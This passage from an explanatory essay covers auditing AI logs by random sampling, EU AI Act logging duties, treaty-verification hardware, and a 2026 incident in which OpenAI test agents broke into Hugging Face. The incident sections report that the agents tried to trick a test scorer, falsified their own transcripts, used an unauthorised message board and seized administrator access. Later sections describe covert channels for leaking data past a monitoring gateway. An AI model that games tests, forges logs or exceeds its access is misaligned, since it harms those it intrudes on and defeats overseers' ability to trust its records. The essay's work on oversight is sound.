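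Anthropic replied that a sample's accuracy depends on its size, not its share of the whole, and that a larger sample would add work for little benefit. It also pointed out that the publishers had previously alleged that millions of records contained the word "lyric", yet now treated requests for lyrics as extremely rare.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as random. Anthropic wanted every record to have the same chance of selection. It objected to hand-picked periods, which might contain too many weekends or too many days around the start of the lawsuit, when the publishers' agents were testing Claude.

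The Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (May 2025) set the sample at 5 million prompt-output pairs. Both experts had accepted any margin of error between 10% and 25% as valid. The court also struck a paragraph by Anthropic's expert because it cited a real source with a title and authors made up by Claude, which Anthropic's lawyers had used to format citations.

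Half of the sample had to come from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it began, with random selection within each period. If daily traffic had been constant, a record from the first period would have been almost six times as likely to be chosen as one from the second. The equal split makes it easier to compare Claude's behaviour before and after the lawsuit, but estimating the overall rate requires weighting each half by its period's traffic. The margin of error within each half is also wider than for the full sample, at about 16%.

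The publishers also produced a sample, made up of only the 4,659 pairs they relied on from their investigators' tests of Claude. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the successes would mean little if each had taken hundreds of failed attempts. In the May order, the court refused because the request was too broad and the unused prompts were protected as lawyers' work. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the court had ordered the publishers to disclose the total number of pairs covered by Anthropic's narrower request. That total lets Anthropic calculate a success rate without seeing the failed prompts.

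Both sides have since asked for summary judgment. The publishers filed Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Moving Separate Statement in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) in March, and the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Anthropic's motion in August.

### Showing the plaintiff only the ambiguous documents

In both cases, one side had to trust the other's selection or see a great deal of unrelated material. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022) proposes a way to reduce both problems when a defendant has to hand over all documents relevant to a lawsuit. In its critical points protocol, the defendant gives every document to a trusted third party, which could be the court or an email storage firm. The protocol then works as follows:

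1. The defendant tells the third party which documents are relevant.
2. The third party assumes that the rest are irrelevant and looks for critical points. These are supposedly irrelevant documents that could be relevant even if every other label were correct.
3. The plaintiff sees the relevant documents and the critical points, and labels them.
4. The court settles any disagreement about the labels.
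5. The third party gives the plaintiff every other document that could still be relevant, given the labels now confirmed.

Suppose ten documents are numbered by their scores, from 1 to 10, and those scoring 7 or more are relevant. If the defendant reports this honestly, document 6 is the only critical point, because a slightly lower cut-off would make it relevant. The plaintiff confirms that document 6 is irrelevant, which rules out documents 1 to 5 as well, so the defendant has revealed only one irrelevant document.

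If the defendant hides document 7, that document becomes the critical point. The plaintiff sees it and objects, and the court agrees. No document has been confirmed as irrelevant, so the cut-off could be anywhere below 7, and the plaintiff gets all ten documents. If the defendant hides document 9 instead, no cut-off fits the defendant's labels, and the plaintiff again gets all ten.

The paper proves that the defendant cannot reveal less by lying. The plaintiff always receives every relevant document, and no protocol with that guarantee can reveal fewer irrelevant documents when the defendant is honest.

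These results assume that a linear classifier can separate the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones without error. The classifier is a single cut-off when each document has one score, and a flat boundary when each has many features. The results also extend to some types of curved boundary.

If the assumption fails, honesty can be the worse choice for the defendant. Suppose document 3 is also relevant, perhaps because it uses a code word that the scoring doesn't recognise. An honest defendant lists documents 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10. No cut-off fits that list, so the plaintiff sees all ten documents. A dishonest defendant leaves out document 3. The plaintiff then checks only documents 6 to 10, finds nothing wrong and never sees document 3.

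The protocol also depends on a complete sampling frame, because a document that never reaches the third party can't become a critical point. For very large collections, the paper suggests running the protocol on a sample. The plaintiff then chooses a classifier that fits the confirmed labels, and the third party applies it to the remaining documents. The plaintiff receives whatever the classifier marks as relevant, so if the classifier missed a document like number 3, the plaintiff might not see it even if the defendant had handed it over.

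## Logs held by AI developers and regulators

The regulator in the running example has the advantage of owning a gateway that every request passes through. A regulator without one has to build its record from complaints, its own test queries and whatever the developer must submit. The developer can log every prompt and answer, along with the model version and settings used for each. During training it can also log the data, the code, the saved checkpoints and the hours each chip ran.

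### What the regulator's record contains

Complaints cover only some of the events. If one in ten people who received a banned answer complained, the regulator would know of four of the 40 events. Four events would refute the claim that none occurred but not the claim that at most 30 did, so the regulator would lose the second dispute even though it is right.

A developer's submissions add detail to the regulator's file but don't make it an independent record. If the regulator's file for the quarter is just the developer's quarterly return, a match between the two records is no evidence about the 40 answers.

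Test queries give the regulator its own record, since it keeps a copy of each question and answer. Suppose its staff send 3,000 queries that look like customers' and later search for them in the developer's log. If the developer had dropped 0.1% of its entries at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one test query was missing. But if it had dropped only banned answers, the regulator would notice only if a test query had produced one. If test queries produce banned answers as often as customers' queries do, 40 times in a million, the chance of that is 11%.

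A regulator's staff will find more banned answers if they deliberately try to provoke them, but the developer may then recognise the queries as tests. The share of these queries that produce banned answers also wouldn't show how often ordinary customers received such answers.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs but does little to make them usable in a dispute. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's provider and the organisation using it to retain the logs they control, generally for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

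When two organisations each have a duty to keep logs, their logs are not independent records, because the same software writes both. An event that the software fails to record may be missing from both. If a dispute begins seven months after the event, both organisations may also have lawfully deleted their logs.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code. An evaluation gives the Commission its own record of the model's current behavior, but not of its past answers.

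Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or giving misleading information. The fine deters a false log only if someone can show it is false. None of these articles requires a developer to commit to its logs in advance, provides for a random draw that neither side controls, or calls for a second, independently written record. The Commission could ask for a random sample of entries, but without an earlier commitment it couldn't tell whether the developer had edited the log beforehand.

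### Two companies' records of one intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held logs of its own side.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected its partners' or customers' data.

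According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, but nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

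The two companies' logs had no common request number, so the companies had to match them using details that appeared in both. A shared credential does not prove that two logs record the same incident, because more than one intruder can obtain a leaked credential. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and the outside account made a coincidence much less likely.

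Hugging Face's record wasn't fully independent either. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. It reconstructed them from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Anything missing from those logs would also be missing from the reconstruction.

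OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. This doesn't conflict with the period Hugging Face gives, which covers every action it recovered rather than only the break-in.

The accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had read the agents' written reasoning held by OpenAI, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, lists finding solutions to specific tasks among the agents' other reasons, which gives Hugging Face's theory some support.

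### What the outside investigators received

Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or the extent of the security damage.

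Wijk and colleagues could ask for data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers state that these redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

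The sampling frame improved during the investigation. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. This left out any relevant agent whose transcript didn't contain those signs. OpenAI later searched for agents that had used an unauthorised message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

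To find out whether agents were missing from the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. Financial auditors test for omissions in the same way. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the dataset captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

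Even if the investigators had traced all 100 sampled messages to agents in the dataset, up to 3% of all messages could still have come from agents outside it, at 95% confidence. That is about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files. Both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't reveal anything missing from both.

### Records that the agents could alter

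The agents had their own reason to falsify the logs. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

At least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, contained false entries of this kind. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the method, but their automated search missed some cases they found in other ways. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, though they note that a successful attempt might leave no trace. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

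OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran it by 19 July, so they could have edited or deleted earlier messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw no successful deletion and consider a significant change unlikely, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the messages on 13 July somewhere the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed those messages later.

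A developer can submit a false log in good faith if the AI agents described in the log can write to it.

The investigators also had to rely on an AI model to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. In an audit, this would be like hiring an expert who had taken part in some of the conversations to read the sealed copies. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

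The investigators didn't check OpenAI's statement that its agents first gained administrator access on 26 June to the software hosting the board. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their task didn't include confirming its claims.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Those researchers could use a list of incidents as a sampling frame, but the company would still write the list.

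### Network taps

OpenAI cooperated with its investigators, but researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have to plan for a state that hides violations. They therefore look for ways to give the verifier its own record.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that the verifier must confirm both that declared uses of AI chips are as described and that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical sources are security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

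A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Both sides would inspect the taps before installation, and a secure facility would compare the captured data with the work the operator had declared. Some versions could be added to existing AI chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

A tap doesn't have to store all the data that passes through it. Suppose it saves 300 snapshots in a 90-day quarter, at random moments that the operator must not know in advance, and the operator then has to show which declared job produced each one. If undeclared work takes up 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one snapshot captures it. A single undeclared job lasting two hours takes up less than 0.1% of the quarter, so the chance of capturing it is only 24%.

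The snapshots are useful only if someone can tell whether the data in them came from the declared job. Baker and colleagues list how to check this as an open research problem, along with designing suitable taps and building secure facilities. They expect states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

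### A gateway that commits to all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It resembles the regulator's gateway in the running example, except that the verifier receives only hashes. The process has five steps:

1. The device intercepts everything that enters or leaves the data centre. It overwrites parts of the network messages that could carry hidden signals, using random numbers that the two sides draw jointly.
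2. It hashes the content of the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of what the verifier receives. The operator can then confirm that nothing but hashes is leaving.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The verifier later selects some of the hashes. For each one, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and reruns the model to see whether it produces the recorded answer.

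The verifier already holds the hashes, which solves the problem of an owner editing its log after learning the sample. Other splitters let each side monitor the other's equipment, so the two sides don't need to agree on a processor they both trust.

One hash can cover several answers. Suppose each hash covers 150 network messages, each carrying one token. If one prompt produces 120 tokens and the next produces 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash, the operator has to send both prompts and both answers to the facility. Covering more messages with each hash takes less storage for hashes but more computation for each check.

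Hashing data in very small groups also lets the verifier guess the contents. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable message, the verifier would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest hashing at least ten tokens together, or grouping about 100 network messages.

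According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random challenges would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there was. In the running example, false entries are a much smaller share of the records, so 3,200 challenges would have a 12% chance of finding at least one of the 40 banned answers.

The operator of a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper puts at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The real cost could be far lower because the estimate assumes very wasteful storage, but the estimate covers only the drives and a single copy of the data. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes for the hashes, or about €3.6 million at the same price. Cankaya and colleagues expect a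 demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device, and the design leaves several ways to send secret messages. The most serious is through the model's own answers. Rounding can change which token a model produces, so the facility has to accept small deviations when it reruns a request, and an operator can hide information in those deviations. The estimated leak is only about 0.1 bits per token, but a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

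An operator could also signal by cutting answers short and blaming hardware faults, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, and the verifier could limit it by looking for unusual failure rates. Rounding allows a larger leak, which tighter control of rounding would reduce.

The device records only traffic that crosses the boundary. It can't stop a secret computation inside the data centre, but it can make it harder to get the results out. It also depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection exists.

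### Re-running declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how rerunning work could help enforce a limit on large training runs. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier reruns part of the declared work to check the register. The data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

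Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 90-day quarter they provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and the register accounts for 20.6 million. The verifier divides the declared work into segments of 100 chip-hours and reruns 300 chosen at random. If all 300 match the register, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the declared work is false, assuming each segment is either entirely genuine or entirely invented.

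That leaves at most about 1.2 million chip-hours unexplained, of which one million are missing from the register and up to 206,000 are falsely declared. If the treaty forbids training runs of more than two million chip-hours, the data centre can't have hosted one that quarter. The reruns take 30,000 chip-hours, about 0.15% of the declared work. An operator could still divide a forbidden run between quarters or data centres, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained hours across all of them.

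The reruns must happen somewhere both sides trust. The operator will want assurance that its models and data can't leak, and the verifier has to know that the operator hasn't tampered with the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that must begin early. They suggest that for some purposes, inspectors with physical access could replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

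After a successful rerun, the facility can confirm that a declared program produced a certain model, but someone still has to decide whether that model breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues treat that decision as a separate task.

### Hardware that nobody declared

All of these calculations start from a list of known chips. In the example, a secret site with 1,000 chips would add 2.16 million chip-hours in the quarter, enough for the forbidden run. The verifier could rerun every declared segment successfully and still not detect the site. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with undeclared material, and neither the gateway nor re-execution solves it.

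Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so the supply chain is easier to monitor, while hidden buildings may be hard to detect. Inspectors could count the chips at known sites and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips could also report their location, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

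Small sites matter because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that sites with about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres. Baker and colleagues also point to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as sources of evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's list.

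A state may also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation. Both options follow the rule that an auditor should count a missing entry as an error, but apply it to a whole site.

### The four assumptions in three settings

The table compares the assumptions behind the sampling protocols with ordinary regulation under the EU AI Act, with the Hugging Face inquiry, and with the proposed methods for verifying a treaty.

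| Assumption | Ordinary regulation | Incident inquiry | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record is accurate | Doubtful: the regulator's record is partial and often comes from the developer | Not established: each company saw mainly its own side, and agents falsified some entries | Possible for traffic through the gateway, but the record omits undeclared hardware |
| A truth source exists | Only if someone kept reliable copies of past answers | In part: investigators could compare transcripts with the message board, but both came from OpenAI | Re-running work in a trusted facility, which states have yet to build |
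| Both parties fix their records before the draw | The Act's logging articles don't require it | No: OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained the power to edit it | Yes, if the gateway works: the verifier receives hashes as the traffic passes |
| The draw is random and neither party controls it | The Act's logging articles don't provide for it | In part: investigators drew 100 messages at random, but from data that OpenAI supplied | Yes, if the verifier picks hashes or segments at random and keeps its choice secret until the operator has committed |
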